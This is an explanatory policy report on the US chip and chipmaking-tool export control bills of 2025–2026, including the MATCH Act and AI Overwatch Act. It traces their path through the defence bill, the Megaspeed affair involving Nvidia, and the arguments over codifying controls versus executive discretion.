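Congress considered the MATCH Act alongside several other bills on chip exports. By the summer of 2026 their supporters were trying to pass the main ones together, inside the annual defence bill, an approach some of the same senators had tried without success in 2025. Congress has passed the defence bill every year for more than half a century, and a measure inside it needs no separate vote. A president who objects to the measure must veto the whole bill to stop it.

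### The GAIN AI Act and the defence bill of 2025

In 2025 lawmakers tried to attach the Guaranteeing Access and Innovation for National Artificial Intelligence (GAIN AI) Act to the defence bill. The act covered finished AI chips, a market the American company Nvidia dominates. Before selling advanced chips to China or another country under a US arms embargo, a company would have had to certify that American customers had been given the first chance to buy them. BIS could still have granted or refused the export licence. Jim Banks, a Republican senator from Indiana, led the effort, with support from Elizabeth Warren of Massachusetts, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee. The Senate included the measure in the defence bill it passed in October 2025.

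The House and Senate normally write different defence bills. Leaders of the two armed services committees then negotiate a single text in private, and both chambers vote on it with little chance to amend it. Nvidia lobbied against the GAIN AI Act with the White House's backing, and the negotiators left the act out of the final text. Banks later said Nvidia had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to fight his bill, Faisal reported.

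In December 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China its H200, a chip one generation behind its Blackwell line. Neither the earlier restriction on these sales nor the decision to relax it required a vote in Congress.

### Two votes in January 2026

The House passed the Remote Access Security Act (H.R. 2683) on 12 January 2026 by 369 votes to 22. The bill would allow the executive to control remote access under the Export Control Reform Act. Export controls traditionally apply when goods, software or technology move. A Chinese company that rents time on Nvidia chips in a Malaysian data centre moves none of these, and BIS had long held that ordinary cloud computing was not an export. A coalition letter that FDD Action (2026) published in June describes the bill's aim as restricting Chinese-affiliated organisations' access to American AI computing and making US cloud providers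 check who their customers are.

Unlike the other bills, this one mainly gives officials more power and lets them decide when to use it. BIS has since acted without the bill, issuing a rule on AI data centres in November 2026. A statute would give such a rule a firmer legal basis, but a later administration could still repeal the rule.

On 21 January the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the AI Overwatch Act (H.R. 6875) 42 to 2. The committee's chairman, Brian Mast, a Florida Republican, had introduced it shortly after Trump's decision on the H200. A Senate version (S. 4456) followed on 30 April. FDD Action's endorsement (2026) lists Banks and Warren as the lead sponsors, joined by two more senators from each party.

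The bill treats advanced AI chips somewhat like weapons. Under arms export law, the administration must notify Congress of a large sale and wait a set period, during which Congress can object. According to Faisal, the version in the December compromise gives Congress 30 days to block a licence for an advanced chip. For the most capable chips, including Blackwell, it bans sales to China and other "countries of concern" for at least 18 months.

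The review period would probably stop few licences. The Supreme Court ruled in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) that Congress cannot overturn an executive decision without sending the president a measure that he can veto. In 2019 Congress passed three resolutions against arms sales to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. Trump vetoed all three, and the Senate failed to override him. A president who wanted to license chips for China could also veto a resolution against the sale, unless two-thirds of each chamber voted to override. The temporary ban is a stronger limit, because lifting it early would take a new law.

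### The April markup

On 22 April the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved 22 bills, most of them on export controls, at a markup, a meeting where members amend bills and vote on them. The committee called it the largest export control markup in the history of Congress. The table groups the bills by purpose and gives the votes from the committee's official summary.

| Purpose | Bills and committee votes |
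|---|---|
| Chipmaking tools | MATCH Act (H.R. 8170, 36–8) |
| Catching and punishing violations | Ten years to bring a case (H.R. 8202, 44–0); higher civil fines (H.R. 5853, 44–0); rewards and protection for whistleblowers (H.R. 6322, 43–1) |
| Staff and systems at BIS | More export control officers abroad (H.R. 4505, 41–3); power to recruit technical experts (H.R. 7003, 42–2); new computer systems (H.R. 4920, 39–5) |
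| Licensing | Prompt processing of applications (H.R. 8289, 44–0); better administration of licences (H.R. 8284, 43–1); a market review for some technology licences (H.R. 8285, 44–0); help for companies with compliance (H.R. 8288, 39–5) |
| Who makes decisions | Faster decisions on the Entity List (H.R. 8169, 44–0); review of how departments settle disputes (H.R. 7962, 44–0); power for State, Defense and Energy to propose rules (H.R. 8036, 25–19) |
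| Allies and evidence | Semiconductor supply-chain coordination (H.R. 6058, 44–0); a State Department report on whether chip controls work (H.R. 8287, 43–0) |
| AI systems | Measures against foreign copying of American AI models (H.R. 8283, 43–0); promotion of American AI exports (H.R. 6996, 37–7) |
| Other | Definitions in export control law (H.R. 6331, 44–0); synthetic biology exports (H.R. 6624, 30–14); a report on threats to the Baltic states (H.R. 5543, 41–3); duties of the ambassador for cyberspace (H.R. 8320, 41–2) |

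Ten of the bills met no opposition. The MATCH Act had eight opponents, more than any other bill except those on synthetic biology and on rule proposals from other departments.

The committee's summary gives only vote totals, without the names of the eight members who opposed the MATCH Act or their reasons. Two other votes that day appear to have followed party lines, with 25 Republicans and 19 Democrats present. H.R. 8036, a Republican bill, passed 25–19, and an amendment by Arizona Democrat Greg Stanton failed 19–25. On those numbers, a majority of each party's members supported the MATCH Act even if all eight opponents belonged to the same party. Scott Perry, a Pennsylvania Republican, proposed an amendment to the MATCH Act and withdrew it, but that does not show how he voted on the bill.

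Bloomberg Law's *AI Export Control Measures Aimed at China Gain Steam in US House* (2026) reported after the markup that industry had already raised concerns about limits on chip tools and that the White House was also likely to object to the bills. Those concerns may explain some of the eight votes, but the report does not link them to particular members.

Several of the smaller bills would affect how well the MATCH Act worked. The Act would require BIS to review tools and factories every year, and perhaps to police Dutch and Japanese companies. The enforcement bills would give the bureau more staff abroad, better computers and more time to bring cases. H.R. 8036 would reduce Commerce's control over rulemaking by letting the State, Defense and Energy departments take proposed rules to the Export Administration Review Board, a cabinet-level body that also settles disputes over licences. The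 MATCH Act would also reduce Commerce's control, by giving most duties jointly to Commerce and State.

Committee approval only makes a bill eligible for a vote by the full House. Faisal's account of the December compromise does not mention any of these smaller bills.

### What each bill controls

The House Foreign Affairs Committee had approved a version of the Chip Security Act (H.R. 3447 and S. 1705) by July, though the bill was not part of the April markup. According to FDD Action's June letter, it would mandate location verification for advanced AI chips and require companies to report suspected diversion. One way to check a chip's location is to send it a message from a server at a known place and time the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is less than 1,500 kilometres from the server.

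The compromise may allow a less technical method. Faisal says the Commerce Department would have to require location tracking or inventory monitoring. On 30 November Nvidia said it would make specialist AI cloud companies outside the United States use its tracking software, which could support government audits. Nvidia could drop that policy at any time, whereas a legal requirement would bind both Nvidia and its competitors.

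| Bill | What it controls | How it limits or widens official discretion |
|---|---|---|
| MATCH Act | Chipmaking tools, parts and servicing | Requires licences for a minimum list of tools, with instructions to refuse or presume refusal; sets a deadline for allies |
| AI Overwatch Act | Sales of advanced AI chips | Bans the best chips for a fixed period; gives Congress 30 days to review other licences |
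| Chip Security Act | The whereabouts of AI chips after export | Obliges Commerce to impose a tracking or monitoring requirement |
| Remote Access Security Act | Use of controlled chips over a network | Gives officials a power to restrict access, which they may choose not to use |
| GAIN AI Act (2025) | Who gets the first chance to buy AI chips | Makes a certificate from the seller a condition of export |

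The chip export bills of 2026 target different ways a Chinese AI company could get more computing power. The AI Overwatch Act would prevent it from buying Blackwell chips under a US licence for at least 18 months. The Chip Security Act is meant to reveal when a chip has left the place where it should be, including when it is smuggled through an intermediary in Southeast Asia. Remote-access controls could stop the company from renting chips in a foreign data centre. The MATCH Act is the only one of these bills that restricts the supply of chips SMIC makes in China with Dutch lithography machines. Tighter controls on American chips would push more Chinese customers towards domestic ones, so the chip bills could help China's manufacturers unless tool controls limit what they can produce.

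The MATCH Act also gives Congress a different role than the AI Overwatch Act does. Under it, lawmakers would set the rules for tools in advance and receive reports on how officials applied them, but would have no special procedure for blocking an individual licence.

### The defence bill over the summer

Baumgartner tried in June to add the MATCH Act to the House defence bill, H.R. 8800, but failed. The House Republican Cloakroom's list of floor amendments, *H.R. 8800*, has more than 300 entries but does not include the MATCH Act, the AI Overwatch Act or the Chip Security Act. Baumgartner's only amendment on the list adds $5 million for research on reactive materials that make munitions more lethal. Either the Rules Committee, which decides what reaches the floor, did not allow his MATCH Act amendment, or he withdrew it. The House did adopt an amendment that bans buying certain semiconductors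 made on silicon carbide wafers in China, but it does not cover exports.

The House passed its defence bill on 22 July, largely along party lines. MeriTalk reports the vote as 219–206, with six Democrats in favour and seven Republicans against, while *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill* (Williams, 2026) reports it as 216–212.

The three chip bills made more progress in the Senate, though less than some announcements suggested. The Senate Armed Services Committee reported its defence bill, S. 4784, on 15 June. Bill Sponsor's copy of the text, *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, has four divisions, covering the Defense Department, military construction, nuclear and other security programmes, and funding tables. The senators managing the bill then planned to add all three chip measures through a manager's amendment, a package of changes they assemble before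 the floor debate.

On 14 July, *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (Senator Jim Banks's office, 2026) announced that the act was in the Senate NDAA. That afternoon, Senate Democrats voted against starting debate on the NDAA because they opposed the war with Iran and the bill's cost. *Tech* (Senator Jim Banks's office, 2026), a press report that the senator republished the next day, described the manager's amendment as a sign of broad support among senior senators but said the bill's prospects were still unclear. It also reported that the managers had cut the ban on Blackwell sales from two years to 18 months. The Chinese government denounced the plan as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

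The Trump administration had not taken a public position on the three bills by mid-July. In August three conservative groups, American Compass, the Foundation for American Innovation and Heritage Action, wrote to Speaker Mike Johnson and Majority Leader Steve Scalise, asking them to make sure the final defence bill contained the measures. Semafor, which first reported the letter, said the White House opposed the measures.

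*Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compared the bill the full House had passed with the one the Senate committee had approved. The full Senate had still not passed its version in mid-October, so the chip measures were in a weaker formal position than the GAIN AI Act had been a year earlier. The full Senate had passed that measure as part of a defence bill, and negotiators still removed it.

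### The Megaspeed affair

In November 2026 a scandal involving Nvidia and Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, made chip exports a much more urgent issue in Congress. In a joint statement of 16 November, the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) said that Commerce had begun investigating Megaspeed in 2024 over possible export control violations. In May 2025 investigators asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to the company. In June Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, and BIS agents visited Megaspeed with Singaporean police and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation.

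Public attention turned to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, over his undisclosed relationship with Alice Huang. *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) described her as suspected of having ties to Chinese intelligence. He resigned around 12 November, and Nvidia reinstated him 11 days later.

The affair also raised questions about the Commerce Department. Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026) summarises reporting by The New York Times. Unnamed officials told the newspaper that Nvidia's general counsel contacted the Megaspeed investigators in August 2025 and cited permission from Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS. The case later moved to the Justice Department at that department's request. Commerce says it acted "strictly by the book", and as of 1 December there were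 no public charges in the case.

Two House Democrats, Gregory Meeks and Sydney Kamlager-Dove, asked Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick for records of Nvidia's contacts with the investigators to learn whether the company had influenced the inquiry, according to EconoTimes' *House Democrats Seek Nvidia Records in Megaspeed Export Probe* (2026).

The case concerned the smuggling of finished chips, so it provides no evidence on whether tool controls work or whether ASML's engineers should be allowed to service machines in China. It mattered to the MATCH Act mainly for political reasons. The bill was already part of a package with two measures on AI chips, and several committees were now investigating the company that had helped defeat the GAIN AI Act. The unproven allegation about Kessler also concerned the office that would take on many of the duties the MATCH Act creates. Members who distrusted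 Commerce's handling of Megaspeed had a new reason to want a law that gave the department firm instructions.

Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) reported that the scandal had revived efforts to pass the bills. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group The Alliance for Secure AI, estimated up to a 65% chance that at least a couple of them would pass. He did not give separate odds for the MATCH Act.

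### The Senate hearing and Tim Scott's endorsement

House members questioned Jensen Huang behind closed doors for more than 11 hours on 1 December. Two days later he testified in public before the Senate Banking Committee, which oversees export controls. He admitted that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China but maintained that the company had obeyed the rules. In his opening statement, which CBS News published before the hearing (*Read Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's opening statement to the Senate Banking Committee*, 2026), he said that Nvidia had not knowingly sold advanced chips to companies that diverted them to China.

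Tim Scott, the committee's chairman and a South Carolina Republican, opened the hearing by warning about smuggling, intermediaries in third countries and remote access. "If advanced chips are going to China, that door must be slammed shut," he said, according to Hendrix's (2026) *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*. Banks asked Huang about Nvidia's lobbying against his earlier bill and remarked that Huang now claimed to support it. Warren backed all three measures, including the one on chipmaking tools.

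Huang also told the senators that Trump had called him twice while he was out of his post. Vice President JD Vance had offered to have administration officials reassure Nvidia's board about his return. The committee has authorised a subpoena for Lutnick in case he does not appear voluntarily on 17 December.

Shortly before the hearing, Scott agreed to let the three chip bills into the defence bill. As chairman of the responsible committee, he could have objected to negotiators including export controls in it. Faisal wrote that House and Senate leaders had already accepted the chip bills and that only Scott's approval was still needed. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) quotes a more cautious Politico report that Scott had signalled his support for the first time.

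The package also includes language backed by Senator Dave McCormick, a Pennsylvania Republican, on Chinese companies' remote access to chips. It therefore covers much of the subject of the Remote Access Security Act, though that act is not one of the three bills.

### Where the bill stood on 7 December

The defence bill's negotiators do not appear to have published a final text by 7 December, although Bloomberg had expected one as early as the previous week. IANS's *Republican Senator says US must pass chip export-control law now* (2026) reports that Banks was still urging the Senate to pass the export controls, and that he argued in a speech at the Reagan National Defense Forum in California that the hearing had shown the need for them. He said the bill also contained export control measures from McCormick, Tom Cotton of Arkansas and Pete Ricketts of Nebraska.

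Banks also cited a survey published for the forum, in which 57% of respondents supported strict limits on sales of the most advanced American AI chips to China and 36% opposed them. That question did not cover chipmaking tools.

Scott was less specific about the timing. EconoTimes' *Scott Seeks Nvidia Board Testimony as Lawmakers Examine How Chips Reached China* (2026) reports that he said in a Fox News interview on 7 December that the three bills could accompany the next legislation that Congress passed and the president signed. The defence bill was the obvious candidate, but his description could also fit another bill.

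Both chambers must still approve the same text before the bill goes to Trump. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, told Marketplace that the president would have to sign almost anything in the defence bill because he wanted more military spending and money for the war with Iran. Trump vetoed a defence bill in December 2020 over provisions unrelated to chips, and Congress overrode him within ten days.

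The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. If the MATCH Act has not passed by then, as part of the defence bill or some other measure, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

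## The sponsors' case for putting the controls in law

The MATCH Act's supporters argue that American controls on chipmaking tools are too loose, that allied controls are looser still, and that a single administration can undo any of them. They often treat these as one complaint, but only the last requires a statute. BIS could tighten its own rules and end the exemption for Dutch and Japanese toolmakers by publishing a notice.

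The sponsors mostly argue that current rules are too loose and that allies' controls lag behind American ones. The Office of Senator Pete Ricketts' *Ricketts, Kim to Introduce MATCH Act* (2026), the press release announcing the Senate bill, gives two reasons for it: Chinese buyers use front companies and subsidiaries to get around restrictions on named firms, and allied companies supply tools and servicing that American companies are not allowed to supply.

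### Too many tools still reach Chinese fabs

Most of the evidence that the controls are too loose comes from the House Select Committee on China, a bipartisan panel that investigates and makes recommendations. Its chairman, John Moolenaar, a Michigan Republican, is an original cosponsor of the bill. The committee's report *Selling the Forges of the Future*, published in October 2025 after an 11-month investigation, is the source of the $38 billion figure for Chinese purchases in 2024.

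The committee obtained sales data from ASML, Tokyo Electron, Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA for their 2022 to 2024 financial years and part of 2025. It showed each company the relevant findings and took some of their comments into account. It assumed the data were accurate and did not look for illegal sales. Staff checked the customers against three US government lists: the Entity List, a Treasury list that limits investment, and a Pentagon list of Chinese military companies. They called a company "restricted" if it or a known affiliate was on any of the three. Many sales to "restricted" companies therefore needed no US licence.

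State-owned companies provided 69% of the toolmakers' Chinese revenue in 2024, or about $26 billion. The committee concluded that rules aimed at particular Chinese firms are inadequate, because the state owns much of the industry and can direct the rest.

The committee's best example of a loose control is ASML's immersion scanners. In late 2023 the Dutch government restricted exports of the three most advanced models to all of China, and Chinese orders for the two newest fell to zero. An older model, the NXT:1980i, needed a US licence only if it was going to certain advanced fabs. Chinese orders for it nearly tripled between 2023 and 2024. China bought 26% of the immersion machines ASML sold in 2022 and 70% of those sold in 2024. The NXT:1980i can make 7nm chips, although the committee acknowledged that Chinese fabs seemed to be doing so with much lower efficiency and yield.

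The countrywide restriction stopped orders for the machines it covered, but under the factory-by-factory restriction buyers could still order the older model for other plants. This is the main reason the sponsors prefer countrywide controls. The same scanner can be used on a 28nm line, which the rules treat as ordinary, or a 7nm line, which they treat as advanced. A supplier must rely largely on what the buyer says the machine is for, and the buyer can later upgrade the line or move the machine.

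Ricketts, a Nebraska Republican, called the present rules "a patchwork of entity-based restrictions that Beijing easily bypasses using front companies". *The MATCH Act Is the Missing Piece* (2026), an article from the conservative technology policy group Foundation for American Innovation, compares enforcement to whack-a-mole and argues that a buyer's corporate structure stops mattering once the sale to China itself is illegal.

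| The control applies to | What officials must find out | How a buyer might get around it |
|---|---|---|
| A factory that makes advanced chips | What the factory makes, now and later | Order for an older line, then upgrade the line or move the tool |
| A named company | Which other firms it owns or directs | Buy through a new company or a sister company |
| A country | Where the tool is going | Smuggle it through a third country |

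The committee had some evidence that purchases shift from listed Chinese firms to unlisted ones. Between 2023 and 2024, Lam's sales to Chinese firms restricted at the time fell by about $900 million. Its sales to all the firms restricted by February 2025 rose by $2 billion, because many of its growing customers were not yet on a list. The committee said Lam "may have" moved sales from listed firms to substitutes. The figures fit that explanation, but they would also fit new fabs buying their first equipment. The committee also showed that Chinese firms had the opportunity to divert scanners to advanced production, but it did not document a case of diversion.

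Countrywide controls also block tools for factories that make only ordinary chips, which some sponsors see as an advantage. The Office of Congressman Michael Baumgartner's *Baumgartner Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Tighten Controls on Sensitive Chipmaking Equipment* (2026) says that older types of Chinese-made chip are now common in American weapons and infrastructure. Moolenaar said in the same announcement that the bill would help ensure that the next decade's growth in chip manufacturing, and the jobs, went to the United States and its allies. Both arguments support limiting China's whole chip industry, not just its production of AI chips.

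The Select Committee wanted to go further than the bill does. It recommended countrywide controls on every tool that can process 300-millimetre wafers, the size that modern fabs use, and automatic Entity List restrictions for makers of logic chips at 45nm and below, instead of 16/14nm. It also wanted to stop fabs anywhere in the world from using Chinese tools alongside American or allied ones.

### Allies sell what American companies may not

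The committee's figures show the gap between American and allied suppliers more clearly. From 2022 to 2024, the three American toolmakers' combined sales to Chinese firms that were restricted at the time fell by 56%, to $786 million. Over the same period, Tokyo Electron and ASML's combined sales to such firms more than tripled. In 2024 Tokyo Electron sold them $1.23 billion of equipment and ASML sold them $2.98 billion.

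Part of the increase may reflect additions to the lists, since an existing customer's orders start to count once the US government restricts that customer. American toolmakers do not make lithography machines comparable to ASML's, so most of ASML's sales did not replace American ones. Tokyo Electron is a better example of the problem because it competes directly with Applied Materials and Lam in deposition and etching.

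The Foundation for American Innovation traced the gap partly to timing and partly to law. Allied governments took 9 to 11 months to follow the American controls of October 2022, which gave Chinese firms time to stockpile. Japan then required licences for exports to all destinations but, unlike the United States, did not presume that it would refuse those for China. The Dutch government also reviews applications case by case.

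Michael McCaul, a Texas Republican and former chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, blamed the Biden administration for failing to get firm commitments. At the April markup he said it had "naively acted on trust", according to the Office of Congressman Michael McCaul's *McCaul Advocates for Stronger Export Controls at Foreign Affairs Committee Markup* (2026). He contrasted this with an "ironclad" agreement that he said Trump had obtained from the Netherlands and Japan in his first term, covering the most advanced lithography machines of ASML and Tokyo Electron. Parts of this account are doubtful, because Tokyo Electron does not make lithography machines and the three-country understanding on tool controls dates from 2023, when Biden was president.

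McCaul said the bill would give the administration 150 days to secure a signed agreement with the allies. The substitute before the committee allowed 240 days, and none of the House texts requires a signed agreement.

Supporters give two reasons for closing the gap. One is fairness to American companies, which Ricketts said the status quo "puts last". The other is security, because China still gets the tool if ASML or Tokyo Electron fills an order that an American company has to refuse. Fairness alone would not require stricter controls, because the United States could instead let Applied Materials and Lam sell what their competitors sell. The security argument rules that out, and it depends on how much China needs the foreign tools.

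BIS could also put pressure on allies without a bill, by using its existing powers to withdraw the exemption for the Netherlands and Japan. The Select Committee recommended this in October 2025 if diplomacy failed. It addressed nearly all its proposals on tool controls that month to BIS and the rest of the executive branch, and asked Congress to legislate mainly on the bureau's resources and on rewards for whistleblowers. By April 2026 its position had changed. The House Select Committee on China's *Buy What It Can, Steal What It Must* (2026), published six days before the markup, recommended passing the MATCH Act. The committee does not explain the change in the published summary, but in the intervening months the administration had approved sales of a powerful AI chip and suspended one of the controls that the committee had just praised.

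### Controls that one administration can undo

The sponsors rarely say openly that the administration has too much discretion. Baumgartner's announcement quotes ten members of Congress, seven Republicans and three Democrats, and none mentions Commerce's freedom to change the rules or Trump's decisions on chips. The Republicans probably did not want to present the bill as a rebuke to a president of their own party.

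Andy Kim, the New Jersey Democrat who leads the Senate bill with Ricketts, came closest when he said that by passing it Congress could show the world "that our export controls are enduring". FDD Action's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026) praises the bill's "codified restrictions on key Chinese chipmakers", but mainly as a way to stop evasion and treat American companies fairly.

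Commentators have made the argument more directly. Tom's Hardware called the transfer of authority from the executive to Congress the biggest change in the bill. ChinaTalk wrote that the controls would become "almost immutable" and that no later administration could reverse them on its own. This overstates how permanent the controls would be under the House texts, which all expire after five years and leave several important judgements to officials.

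Other bills by two senior members of the House Foreign Affairs Committee reflect their distrust of executive discretion. Brian Mast, the chairman, wrote the AI Overwatch Act to give Congress a say over licences for advanced chips. McCaul's bill on licence administration, H.R. 8284, would force BIS to turn its private letters to companies into public rules. McCaul called the letters "shadow regulations" and said that one company could receive a restriction while its competitor carried on, unaware that the rules had changed. He also said that "Congress must verify" whether the controls on sensitive technology were working.

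The MATCH Act would also use such letters, but for a different purpose. When BIS extended US controls, the April substitute in the U.S. House would require it to send the heads of foreign toolmakers letters explaining the new rules and the penalties for breaking them.

### The H20 and H200 decisions

The case against leaving these choices to the executive rests largely on what happened to Nvidia's chips. Nvidia designed the H20 for the Chinese market, keeping its performance below the limits BIS had set in October 2023. In April 2025 the Trump administration told Nvidia it would need a licence to sell the chip there, and the company took a charge of $4.5 billion for stock and orders it could no longer use. In July the administration reversed itself and said it would grant the licences. In August Nvidia agreed to give the US government 15% of its revenue from the sales.

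Within about four months, the administration had imposed a control, abandoned it and attached a payment to the exports. Whether or not its reasons were good, companies and allied governments could not have predicted the policy a few months ahead.

The December 2025 decision on the H200 was more important because the H200 is a much more powerful chip. Trump allowed sales only to approved Chinese customers and required that the government receive 25% of the revenue. In January 2026, BIS replaced the presumption of denial for such chips with case-by-case review. That was still the policy in December 2026, according to Faisal.

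Both decisions concerned finished chips. No administration has made a comparable reversal on the tool controls, though ChinaTalk reported in June that the Trump administration had considered loosening existing chip controls. The case for the MATCH Act is therefore partly precautionary. If a president can sell access to advanced chips, supporters can reasonably worry that he or a successor might also sell access to the machines that make them.

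### The affiliates rule and the trade truce

The suspension of the affiliates rule is a closer precedent, because the rule would have restricted many buyers of chipmaking tools. It would have extended Entity List restrictions to any company at least 50% owned by a listed company, and to any company at least 50% owned by one of those affiliates. BIS would no longer have had to find and list each subsidiary.

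The Select Committee welcomed the affiliates rule in its October report, saying it might let BIS respond more quickly when Chinese firms hid their connections. It wanted a lower ownership threshold for the affiliates of Chinese fabs. But after Trump and Xi Jinping agreed a trade truce at the end of October, BIS suspended the rule for a year from 10 November, about six weeks after it took effect. In return, China suspended broad new controls on rare earths, metals that many electronics manufacturers need.

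The Bureau of Industry and Security extended the suspension to 10 January 2027, a decision that DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) linked to the continuing truce. Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026) reported that China's commerce ministry announced a matching extension on 9 November 2026, keeping its export controls on 16 American organisations suspended for two more months. The ministry said this carried out what the two governments had agreed in their latest round of trade talks.

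The rule was still suspended on 7 December. The suspension is now due to end a week after the current Congress expires, so the administration may have to decide whether to restore the rule at almost the same time as the MATCH Act's sponsors learn whether they must reintroduce the bill.

For supporters of a statute, the episode shows that an administration can trade away a security control. BIS had presented the rule as a way to close a loophole, and the administration left that loophole open when it suspended the rule. Under the MATCH Act, an administration could still offer China concessions in other areas, but it would need a new law to remove an immersion scanner or a SMIC fab from the bill's minimum coverage before the Act expired.

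### Licences for SMIC and the loss of staff

Supporters can also point to discretion that BIS used before Trump returned to office. SMIC's lenient terms on the Entity List date from the first Trump administration. The licence records that the Select Committee obtained from two toolmakers cover a period almost entirely under Biden.

| Applications to supply SMIC and its affiliates | First toolmaker, 2021–2024 | Second toolmaker, January 2021–September 2024 |
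|---|---|---|
| Approved | 110 | 39 |
| Denied | 22 | 5 |
| Returned without action | 32 | 13 |
| Pending | 32 | 9 |
| Total | 196 | 66 |

BIS approved more than half of each company's applications. Of those it either approved or denied, it approved 83% for the first company and 89% for the second. The committee acknowledged that the exports were very likely not advanced equipment, so BIS may have been applying the policy as written. But the figures still show that a company on the Entity List can buy large amounts of equipment, and that administrations of both parties have allowed it.

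A staff shortage makes case-by-case decisions even harder. Experienced officials left BIS in 2025, including Matthew Borman, a career official who had helped run its export control policy under several presidents. By August, thousands of licence applications were waiting for a decision. The Select Committee said in October that the bureau "simply needs more people", including lawyers, enforcement officers and specialists on China.

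The bureau's loss of staff strengthens the case for countrywide controls, which require less investigation of individual buyers. It is a weaker argument for the statute as a whole, because the MATCH Act would give the bureau more work, possibly including licensing thousands of servicing visits by foreign engineers, and none of the House texts provides money or staff for it.

### Covering new subsidiaries by law

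The bill responds to the suspension of the affiliates rule by defining a restricted company broadly enough to include firms that do not yet exist. Tom's Hardware inferred from the introduced version that the bill would automatically cover a subsidiary created next year or a joint venture under a new name. While the rule is suspended, BIS instead has to identify each new firm and add it to the Entity List.

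A group of companies in Shenzhen shows why the wording matters. In December 2022, the US placed restrictions on Pengxinwei, a chipmaker that the Select Committee describes as part of Huawei's network. Its owner, an investment company owned by the Shenzhen city government, also owns the chipmakers SwaySure and Pengxinxu. BIS did not list those two until December 2024, and in the meantime both were among the top 30 Chinese customers of all five big toolmakers.

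Even the affiliates rule would not have reached SwaySure and Pengxinxu through Pengxinwei. The rule extends restrictions from a listed company to the firms it owns, but these three companies only share a parent. The MATCH Act as introduced also covers factories that share an owner with a restricted company. The chipmakers' parent, the Shenzhen investment company, also owns the toolmaker SiCarrier. Because the bill restricts all Chinese toolmakers, it would have covered the three chipmakers too.

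The committee text loses part of this advantage because its list of factories is shorter. It would cover a new chipmaker without corporate ties to SMIC, CXMT, YMTC or a Chinese toolmaker only if that company made advanced chips. Officials would therefore have to find out what the factory was making, which the sponsors say officials cannot do reliably.

A broad clause on affiliates makes it illegal to supply a disguised subsidiary without a licence, but somebody still has to discover that the buyer is a subsidiary. The Select Committee also noted that Chinese firms "do not need official corporate links to cooperate effectively" in evading controls. This is why the countrywide list matters so much to the sponsors. Ownership makes no difference for the tools on it, unless the buyer qualifies for the exemption for existing foreign-owned fabs.

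### A threat that allies would believe

A statute might also make it easier to persuade the allies. The Foundation for American Innovation argued that a legal deadline would make the threat of unilateral American controls credible. A Dutch minister who expects the White House to change its mind has good reason to wait, but would have less if the law required BIS to act on a fixed date.

CNAS supported the bill but said that Washington looks inconsistent to allied governments, which had seen an executive branch that seemed open to business with China and a Congress that proposed stricter controls. This made export controls appear negotiable. Also, no country wants to be the first to give up the Chinese market. A law with a common deadline could help with both problems, provided that allies expected the administration to enforce it.

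CNAS saw a harder problem in the fact that the bill would ask Dutch and Japanese companies to give up much of their Chinese revenue while American companies could still sell China some advanced AI chips. It called this "a hard ask" and said Washington should show that it was willing to tighten its chip controls too. The reported December package would partly do this by temporarily banning Blackwell sales. But it would still let the administration license H200s unless Congress blocked a sale, so Nvidia's exports could continue even if the Dutch government refused ASML's.

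Making controls permanent can also conflict with keeping them current. In October 2024 Moolenaar and Raja Krishnamoorthi of Illinois, then the committee's senior Democrat, warned the Dutch and Japanese governments that controls would lose their effect if updates took a year or more. BIS can act much faster. Its November 2026 rule on AI data centres took effect three days after BIS filed it for public inspection, according to Morrison Foerster. BIS could still add tools at that speed under the MATCH Act, because the Act's list is a minimum. But if a listed tool turned out to be harmless, or China began to make an equivalent, officials might need Congress to take it off the list.

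## The administration's response and the case for keeping discretion

The officials who would carry out the MATCH Act have said very little about it in public. As of 7 December 2026, neither Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick nor Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, appears to have said whether he supports it. The State and Defense departments do not appear to have taken a public position either. Evidence of the administration's views comes mainly from press reports and from Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the economic talks with China. Much of that evidence concerns AI chips, or all the chip bills together.

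### What officials have said about the bill

The White House usually sets out its view of a major bill in a statement of administration policy, which it sends to Congress as a floor vote approaches. It does not appear to have issued one on the MATCH Act, perhaps partly because the Act has not yet come before either full chamber.

Openly opposing the bill would also be awkward for the president, because he would be criticizing senators of his own party for being too hard on China. Senate Democrats' *Leader Schumer and Senators Kim, Ricketts, Risch Introduce MATCH Act* lists James Risch, an Idaho Republican, and Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader, as sponsors alongside Kim and Ricketts.

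Press reports nevertheless suggest White House opposition. In April, when the administration had so far held back on significant new curbs, Bloomberg Law expected the White House to object, and in August Semafor reported that it was opposed. Both were writing about the export control bills as a group, however. The White House's opposition to the GAIN AI Act in 2025 is a poor guide to its view of tool controls, because that bill concerned a different product and different companies.

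Bessent has come closest to taking a public position. On 15 November he told Fox News "I don't think we need the legislation", because the government already had the rules it needed and only had to enforce them (Stanciuc, *Bessent on AI chip curbs*, 2026). He was talking about the whole package, which covers chipmaking equipment, and did not single out the MATCH Act. Five days later he told CNBC that "the proper chip restrictions are in place", referring to older Nvidia chips (PBS News, *Bessent says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports*, 2026).

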